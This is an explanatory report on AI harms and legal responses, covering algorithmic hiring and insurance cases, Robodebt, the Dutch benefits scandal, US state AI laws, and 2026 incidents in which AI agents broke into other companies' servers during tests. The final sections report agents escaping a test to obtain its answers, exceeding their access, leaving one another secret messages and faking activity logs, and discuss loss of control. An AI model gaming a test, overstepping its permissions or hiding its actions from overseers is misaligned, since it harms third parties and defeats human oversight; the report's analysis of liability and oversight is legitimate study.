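Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employer websites that ran on Workday software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

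Federal discrimination law applies to employers, and Workday was not the employer in any of these cases. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint. In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the law, filed a brief supporting Mobley, and in July Lin let the case continue. The statutes also cover an employer's agents, and she reasoned that a company could not "escape liability for discrimination by delegating" hiring to someone else, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. Software that recommends some applicants and rejects others may be an agent, though a spreadsheet that applies an employer's own filter would not be.

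Lin has not ruled on whether the software discriminates. Mobley's surviving claims rest on disparate impact, which means a practice excludes one group far more than another, regardless of intent. If a tool passed 50 of every 100 younger applicants and 30 of every 100 older ones, those rates would be strong evidence, but rejected applicants cannot see them.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40, who could then receive notice and choose to join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. On 23 April President Trump had ordered the EEOC to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, so the agency could no longer support claims of this kind. The order did not affect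 Mobley because Congress had given workers their own right to sue.

Since then, the plaintiffs have won most of the legal arguments. In 2026 Lin held that the age statute protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In June she let applicants from outside California sue under that state's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026). On 6 July she refused Workday an early appeal, according to the list of rulings in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

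They have had less success getting evidence. When they asked for data on the race, sex and age of the people used to test the software, Workday replied that no such data existed. In May 2026, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), a magistrate judge ruled that the company did not have to hand over its customers' applicant records, because its contracts make them the property of the employers. She also held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests, since its lawyers had selected the data. A company can therefore test for bias under its lawyers' direction and keep the results from the people it may have harmed. This limits Wagner's argument that lawsuits bring out what companies know. Colorado has tried to deal with automated decisions by statute instead.

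### UnitedHealth's predictions of care

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, his private Medicare insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued the insurer in November 2023, alleging that a program called nH Predict had replaced doctors' judgment. The program compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

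The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to the share of denials that patients overturned on appeal. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal about 20 of every 10,000 denials and overturn 18, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal, so the 90% figure may not hold for the rest. The low appeal rate may be more troubling, because it would let an insurer gain from wrong denials even if it lost nearly every appeal.

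In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law displaced most of the patients' claims, leaving breach of contract and a related claim of bad faith. Those two can proceed because UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The trial will therefore be about who made the decisions, and only indirectly about whether the predictions were good. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage.

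That narrow question also shaped discovery. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it developed nH Predict, the savings it expected, how it assessed the staff who coordinated patients' care, and what its internal AI review board did. The company can keep the source code and the underlying data, because the court thought them irrelevant to a contract claim. The order cites a Senate investigation, which found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled once it began using the tool. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of any wider push to cut costs.

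UnitedHealth now wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts decline to second-guess prices that a regulator has accepted. The patients say they overpaid for the service they received, and Medicare officials review the plans' bids. In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients object that the company missed the deadline for adding defences by more than a year, despite having known of their overpayment claim for over two years. They also want to know whether the company told Medicare officials about nH Predict, which matters for any AI company that hopes to use an agency's approval as a defence.

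Under Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after the complaint and more than five after Lokken's insurer stopped paying. Medicare's regulator moved faster. In April 2023, seven months before the lawsuit, it required private plans to follow Medicare's coverage rules, and it later told them that an algorithm could not override a patient's individual circumstances.

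### Robodebt

The Australian government caused a larger harm with much simpler software. From July 2015, its welfare department compared the fortnightly earnings people on benefits had reported with their yearly income in tax records. It divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and claim benefits. The system would average her A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight, treat that as undeclared income while she was on benefits, and bill her. People then had to prove the bills wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

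The department wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected around A$750 million of it. Two mothers told a later inquiry that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The scheme was unlawful from the start, and government lawyers had raised doubts about its legality in 2014. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department treated each ruling as applying only to that case. It never appealed, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with the same kind of debt never learned of the rulings. The government abandoned the method in November 2019, after more than four years, when it was about to lose a test case in federal court.

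Refunds followed in 2020. A class action then brought A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 per person. The people who designed the scheme lost power in the 2022 election, and the new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. In its 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also uncovered evidence that the class-action lawyers had not obtained through discovery. They used it to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

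### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance. For years, if the tax authority found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, it demanded the whole year's allowance back. Families owed tens of thousands of euros, and many lost their homes or jobs. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning program to choose which applications to check, with Dutch citizenship as one factor. The program helped decide whom officials investigated, but the bills were ruinously large because of how officials and judges interpreted the law.

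These parents could go to court, but they lost. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019. When parents asked for their files, the authority sent pages with most of the text blacked out. A lawyer representing parents from one childcare agency, two members of parliament and a few journalists kept pressing the issue. Officials had stopped payments to that agency's parents in 2014, so the practice lasted at least five years.

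In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee published the report "Unprecedented Injustice", and Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over it the next month. His party won the election two months later, and he was prime minister again within a year of resigning. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and has since recognised more than 40,000 of them, for a total of at least €1.2 billion. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

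### Evidence, access to court and time

| Case | Who held the main evidence | Who could act | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | The company | State permit office, NHTSA, the injured woman | 22 days to the suspension, about a year to the penalties |
| Autopilot | Tesla | NHTSA, victims and their families | 7½ years from the first US death to the large recall; just over 6 from the Benavides crash to the verdict |
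| Waymo and school buses | Bystanders and schools, as well as Waymo | NHTSA | About 3 months to the recall |
| Workday | Employers and Workday | Rejected applicants, the EEOC | Nearly 4 years in court without a finding on bias |
| UnitedHealth | The insurer | Patients, mainly for breach of contract; Medicare's regulator | At least 5 years from the end of Lokken's cover to trial |
| Robodebt | The department | Each debtor alone, later a class action | Over 4 years until it stopped |
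| Dutch benefits | The tax authority | Parents, who lost until 2019 | At least 5 years |

California could stop Cruise within weeks because the company needed a permit to operate. The state suspended the permit first and left Cruise to show that it was safe to resume. Tesla needs no such permit to sell a Level 2 system, so NHTSA had to build a case that Autopilot was defective before it could force a recall. Waymo's critics had their own video, so nobody had to wait for the company's data.

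A clear law was not enough by itself. Robodebt broke Australian law more plainly than any chatbot has been shown to break American law, but the department held the records, the legal advice and the unpublished rulings. A regulator can be expected to have no stake in defending a private company, whereas people challenging a welfare agency rely on the same government to investigate it. That may be why it took a change of government in Australia and a parliamentary revolt in the other country to hold the agencies to account.

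Regulators and lawsuits also produced different results. The Autopilot recall reached two million cars without compensating anyone. In Benavides, the jury awarded two families a large sum, but the verdict didn't change any cars. These cases can't establish whether drivers would have been worse off without a regulator, because Tesla updates its software constantly and might have added the warnings anyway, or lawsuits alone might have pushed it to do so.

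Two days after California acted, Cruise halted its driverless cars everywhere, including its taxis in Texas, where the state did not then require a permit. Researchers therefore could not compare California with a state that left the service running after the crash, which could have been a fairer test.

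## What US states have enacted

States have passed enough AI laws since 2024 to test what Birkland and Kingdon would predict about publicised harms and ready-made proposals.

| Law or bill | Subject | Event behind it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | Biased automated decisions | No single event | Signed May 2024, replaced 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophes | None yet | Vetoed September 2024 |
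| California SB 53 | Catastrophes | None yet | Signed September 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Sewell Setzer's death | Signed October 2025 |
| California AB 316 | Defences in AI lawsuits | One failed defence in Canada | In force January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophes | None yet | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophes | None yet | Enacted mid-2026 |
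| California SB 1119 | Chatbots and minors | Adam Raine's death | Signed September 2026 |
| New York S9051B | Chatbots and minors | Reported harm to children | Signed October 2026 |

### Two deaths and two Californian laws

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025), a summary for senators before their final vote, quotes Senator Steve Padilla on why he wrote the bill. He cited a Florida teenager who "tragically ended his life" after becoming attached to a chatbot. The bill passed its first committee in April 2025, six months after the teenager's mother, Megan Garcia, sued. It later passed the Senate 28 to 5 and the Assembly 59 to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, twenty months after Garcia's son Sewell died.

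The California Legislature's statute *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also say that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. Ruth's health app would probably fall outside the law, since it answers questions and doesn't keep up a relationship with the user.

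Anyone injured because an operator broke these rules can sue for a court order, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The statute doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If a court counted each missed reminder separately, a company that let a 14-year-old talk for nine hours without a reminder would owe $3,000. Fixed sums helped make lawsuits over face scans worth bringing, and they could do the same here, although the plaintiff must still show some injury. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim yet. Operators' first annual reports to the state, which will include the number of crisis referrals they made, are due from July 2027.

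It is uncertain whether the law would have saved Sewell. In the last exchange his mother describes, he asked the character about coming home to it. A system that looks for talk of suicide could easily miss that.

An earlier, stricter draft would have banned reward systems designed to keep users engaged and required independent audits, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243*, a committee analysis of that version. The state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and the children's group Common Sense Media supported that draft. The Assembly then removed the audits and narrowed the other duties, and neither group appears on the final list of supporters. TechNet, a trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed even the weaker bill. So did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argued that the state was regulating speech by its content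 and that nobody could tell what would count as an adequate "protocol".

The audit requirement returned a year later. In September 2026 Newsom signed legislation that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. SB 1119, which legislators named after Adam Raine, limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The duty to alert parents closely matches the Raines' untested allegation that nobody acted when OpenAI's monitoring flagged Adam's messages. This is good evidence for Lytton's view that a lawsuit can shape how legislators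 see a problem before anyone has won the case.

Newsom signed each law about a year after the lawsuit most closely connected with it. The similar timing is probably due more to California's legislative calendar than to grief or publicity, because the governor signs most of a year's bills in September and October.

### A defence that had never worked

California's AB 316 concerns the argument that a company isn't responsible because its AI acted on its own. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) states that no defendant was known to have won with this argument. Its one example is a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's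 argument and ordered it to pay him C$812.

The bill's sponsors, two children's advocacy groups, did not want to wait "decades" for courts to settle the point. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce said they understood the aim but feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The enacted law, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, expressly preserves evidence on all three.

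That concession limits the statute's effect. The companies in Ruth's case could not tell a jury that the chatbot decided by itself to say "once a day", but they could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer, which is much the same argument and is allowed. AB 316 is best understood as a way to prevent a bad precedent, and it seems unlikely to change many verdicts.

### Laws for disasters that had not happened

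California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious attempt at a state law on AI catastrophes. It would have required the largest developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, keep a means of shutting them down, and hire outside auditors every year. Eight Californian members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill, calling the risks "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He vetoed it in late September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, says he thought it too broad and not properly based on risk. Critics also objected that the bill identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, a measure they expected to become outdated.

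The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of that fight. SB 53, which Wiener wrote next and Newsom signed in September 2025, follows this pattern. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to McGuireWoods (2025), developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. From 2027, the public will see anonymised summaries of the incidents.

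Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the California bill and that its authors gave up provisions on safety and liability. Its sponsors were advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project. No injured person backed the bill, which may help explain why it gave injured people no right to sue.

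*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends starting with disclosure. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may act too late, so the first law should produce the evidence for the next one. Wagner hoped lawsuits would produce evidence in much the same way, but a report to an emergency agency can be filed before anyone is harmed.

New York's RAISE Act, written by Assemblyman Alex Bores, became law in December 2025. According to AI Law Wiki, amendments in March 2026 limited it to developers with revenue above $500 million, cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which Duball and White, in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, call possibly the most stringent of the three because it adds yearly outside audits. All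 three laws count against Birkland's theory, since legislators passed them when an AI catastrophe had only been forecast.

### The first test of incident reporting

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers. A month later a state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

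Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how that could be. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories, and three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, but it has three conditions:

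- The model used deceptive techniques to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had been testing hacking skills and had not set out to provoke deception. They were unsure about the first condition, but it looks easier to meet now. In late August, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow spoke before that report came out. The third condition is still the hardest to meet, because one break-in with little damage falls far short of 50 deaths.

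Even if an incident had been reportable, the state would have learned little, since the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that would surprise officials, such as an unexpected capability or a failed safeguard. Under the present definition, a developer must decide how much an event indicates about future risk before reporting it, although the purpose of reporting is to let others judge that risk.

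In February, before the break-in, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without keeping the safety commitments that SB 53 made binding (Fortune, 2026). Only the attorney general's office can take such a complaint to court under the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the break-in.

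Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he has a political interest in saying so because he is running for Congress on the issue. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Outside auditors might have noticed warning signs, since OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The ability to shut models down would have helped only if someone had chosen to use it. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who signed the 2024 letter, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still thinks regulation should come from the federal government.

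OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The hack did change the politics, though it came after the law was enacted and the law had missed it.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the first broad state law on automated decisions in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and businesses pressed for changes. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. It is therefore unknown whether the law would have reduced discrimination, as supporters predicted, or driven companies away, as opponents predicted.

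The replacement settles how to divide fault between developers and deployers, a question that existing law leaves to judges. When someone sues under the state's discrimination law over a decision that software materially influenced, each company bears fault in proportion to its part in the decision, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. For example, if a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the jury puts 60% of the fault on the company that built a biased screening tool and 40% on the employer that used it without checking, the developer owes $60,000 and the employer owes $40,000.

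Under the rule, a software company can share the blame, a point Derek Mobley had to spend more than a year establishing against Workday. But the rule may reduce what applicants collect. If courts read it to mean that each company owes only its own share, an applicant would collect $40,000 when the developer is bankrupt. Under the alternative, joint and several liability, the employer would have to pay the full amount. A plaintiff who sues only the software company, as Mobley did, could also lose whatever share the jury assigns to employers.

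### Chatbot laws in other states

Twelve states had laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Ten of the laws date from 2026, and both Republican states, such as Idaho and Nebraska, and Democratic states, such as Oregon and Washington, have passed them. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Idaho closely copied Nebraska's law, which is the kind of ready-made proposal Kingdon described.

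The strictest laws differ in what they make a company responsible for. Most states require "reasonable measures" to protect minors, so a company that tried and failed may have obeyed the law. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot that they could reasonably foresee is *capable* of certain harmful interactions. Read literally, that might rule out most general chatbots, because a persistent teenager can draw almost any of them into such interactions. New York's new law forbids twelve kinds of design, including those that make a chatbot pretend to have feelings, flatter a child or encourage secrecy. The attorney general enforces it and can seek damages, a shutdown of the chatbot or the destruction of data. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined. A rule that separates flattery from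 ordinary encouragement is hard to write.

Oregon, like California, lets injured people sue for $1,000 per violation, and Washington allows private suits under its consumer-protection law. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that such suits invite bad-faith claims against small companies. It also describes a Tennessee statute, SB 1493, that makes knowingly training an AI to provide emotional support a serious felony. Tobey and colleagues leave Tennessee out of their list of twelve states, which is surprising if the final text contains that provision.

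None of these statutes would make a health app check Ruth's dose. Colorado's comes closest, by limiting chatbots that present themselves as health professionals. As Kuran and Sunstein would expect, legislators have concentrated on the subjects of the best-known lawsuits, which are children, suicide and simulated friendship. Medical errors have had fewer well-known victims. But Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of millions of harmful conversations about suicide suggests that this harm is not rare, so the attention to it may be deserved.

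### The proposed liability shield

No state appears to have passed a general liability shield for AI developers. The most prominent attempt, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have protected developers of the most advanced models from liability for a "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system that did something criminal with no meaningful human involvement. A developer would have been protected if it had published and followed a safety protocol, published a transparency report, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

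Under the bill's threshold, a careless developer whose system seriously injured 99 people could have owed all of them compensation, but if it had injured 100, the developer might have owed nothing. Weil already worried that companies couldn't pay for the largest harms, and this bill would have removed their duty to pay.

Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI testified for the bill and Anthropic opposed it, and that an Anthropic lobbyist called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI argued that the approach reduced serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that state of mind doesn't usually matter legally in highly dangerous activities, and that proving an AI company acted intentionally would be very hard. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible".

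In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the shield and had only stayed silent about it, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), that bill went to a Senate committee on 18 February. It doesn't appear to have gone any further.

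Gun and vaccine makers won liability protection after years of lawsuits. OpenAI's first attempt to get similar protection came before any court had held an AI developer liable for a catastrophe, and it caused the company some embarrassment. AI companies have done better by narrowing bills that were going to pass anyway, as they did with California's SB 53.

### What the bill counts leave out

State legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 2026. Nearly 100 dealt specifically with chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Tobey and colleagues list ten companion-chatbot laws from 2026. Including the later ones in California and New York, states enacted roughly one law for every eight chatbot bills.

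The number of AI bills and laws is a poor measure of safety. The bills include SB 3444, whose purpose was to take away a victim's claim. The enacted laws include Colorado's first AI Act, which never protected anyone, and Tennessee's SB 1700, which commissioned a study. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 share a definition, so an incident that one doesn't cover is unlikely to be covered by the others.

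Nine of the twelve companion-chatbot laws take effect only in 2027, and WashU Law lists Idaho's and Nebraska's for 1 July of that year. Idaho's statute therefore doesn't protect a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot in December 2026, though trackers have listed the law since April. A count of enacted laws also doesn't show who may enforce them or whether the enforcers have the budget to do so. Federal officials may challenge some of these statutes before anyone uses them.

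## Congress and the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

Congress has passed far fewer AI laws than the states. It moved quickly on one harm, fake sexual images of real people, but has so far passed no law in response to the 2026 break-ins, in which AI agents got into other companies' computers during tests.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photos of her into nude pictures and posted them on Snapchat. The pictures stayed up for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office called the company. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate approved it that December, but the House ran out of time. Congress passed it in 2025, with Melania Trump's support and a House vote of 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

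The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites and apps must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced this requirement since May 2026.

The response came 19 months after Berry's pictures, and more than seven years after people began sharing AI-made pornography with celebrities' faces in 2017. The shorter lag fits Kingdon's account better than Birkland's, because Berry's case gave a senator a victim whose story he could tell but was never a sudden public disaster.

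Several features made the Act easy to vote for. The wrongdoer is the person who posts the picture, so Congress did not have to decide whether an AI system is a product or what caused an injury. The Act puts no duty on the companies that build image generators. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap all supported it, and it left state laws in place. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that a 48-hour deadline would lead sites to delete lawful pictures after false complaints.

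Victims can't sue under the Act. The DEFIANCE Act would let them sue people who knowingly make or share such images. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, while the chatbot Grok was producing sexualised pictures of real people for users of X. In June, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the Senate vote as the bill's latest step.

### What the agents did

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the best-known break-in without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, hired outside investigators and told the police.

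Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off, when they entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype for internal research, which the company has since deactivated. OpenAI later added that the models had also entered four accounts at other online services in the same incident, and a few more during other tests.

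Each company credits its own staff with noticing the activity. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not managed to analyse its logs.

OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes misbehaviour between May and July. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on what OpenAI chose to publish about the earlier weeks.

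Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note for clients. By 9 September it had added a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real. CNN reported similar events at Meta (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and The Indian Express reported them at Google (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

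The known damage is small. Even 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that considers loss of control over AI the world's most pressing problem, acknowledges in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the incidents have not done significant harm. Other developers' disclosures came close together after OpenAI's, so the cluster may partly reflect when companies started looking for such incidents.

### What the UN panel concluded

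The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel's 40 experts chose the OpenAI break-in for their first brief. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says researchers had long warned about three conditions: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He thinks all three were present in a real system in the summer of 2026. The panel thinks the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it worries more that current training can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

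Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that calling the break-ins misalignment makes a company's failure look like a technical mystery. OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and weakly enforced limits, and the agents took the shortcut it had left open. The panel mentions civil liability but sees difficulties over causation, the meaning of reasonable care and losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues reply that liability for corporate misconduct is already reason enough to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

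If the break-in was a strange new behaviour, OpenAI can argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. If the agents did roughly what their instructions and surroundings encouraged, a jury could expect a careful company to have foreseen it. The panel's evidence helps a plaintiff, since Bengio says the warnings were old. Any developer whose agents do the same in 2027 will find it very hard to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

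### Whether anyone is liable

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without permission. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the reported actions would probably break that law if a human had taken them. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have picked Hugging Face as a target, and courts have not settled whether a model's pursuit of a goal counts as its maker's intention. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if an employee had watched the agents leave the test and let them continue. OpenAI did notice irregular activity in May, but noticing it is very different from intending a break-in. The law firm sees a similar gap in Britain's computer-crime law of 1990, which may not cover a company that carelessly releases a system able to break into computers.

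A federal appeals court ruled on a related question on 4 August 2026. Perplexity sells an AI agent that shops on Amazon for customers, and Amazon wanted to keep it out. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the court's view that the customer who gives the agent a task is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. This protects companies that sell agents to the public, but it may not help OpenAI, which gave its models the task itself. The comparison is imperfect, because Perplexity's customers wanted the agent to visit Amazon and OpenAI never told its models to visit Hugging Face. The court also decided only whether Amazon was likely to win.

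The CFAA also lets victims sue if their losses reach $5,000 in a year. Those losses include the cost of investigation and repair, so Hugging Face would easily meet the threshold. It would still have to prove that the access was intentional. Congress excluded civil claims under the CFAA for negligent software design, which would be an obstacle to arguing that OpenAI built its agents carelessly.

Ordinary negligence law fits the facts better, because it asks whether OpenAI took reasonable care when it tested hacking skills with the safeguards off. An expert told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, but said he didn't know the details of OpenAI's arrangements. Negligence law seldom covers financial loss alone, so Hugging Face would have to show some other harm, and would probably point to the machines it had to rebuild. If California law applied, AB 316 would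 stop OpenAI from arguing that the models acted by themselves.

OpenAI could share the blame with others, because its models got out through a flaw in another company's software and Hugging Face's own defences failed. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, describes a gap in liability among four companies. A California court would deal with this by dividing the fault, but each defendant can still owe all of the plaintiff's financial losses except the share that was the plaintiff's own fault. Suppose Hugging Face spent $2 million on the clean-up and a jury put 70% of the fault on OpenAI, 20% on the software supplier and 10% on Hugging Face. OpenAI could owe $1.8 million, and would have to recover $400,000 of it from the supplier.

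A bill of that size would hardly change OpenAI's behaviour. Weil designed his proposal for near misses like this one, but under present law Hugging Face could expect to recover little more than its costs. It also has reasons not to claim them. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters that he saw "no malicious intent", and OpenAI has given the company access to its advanced security tools. As of early December 2026, Hugging Face appears not to have sued, and no criminal charges appear to have been brought. Shavell expected liability to fail where victims don't sue, though he had in mind people who don't know what harmed them rather than business partners of the company responsible.

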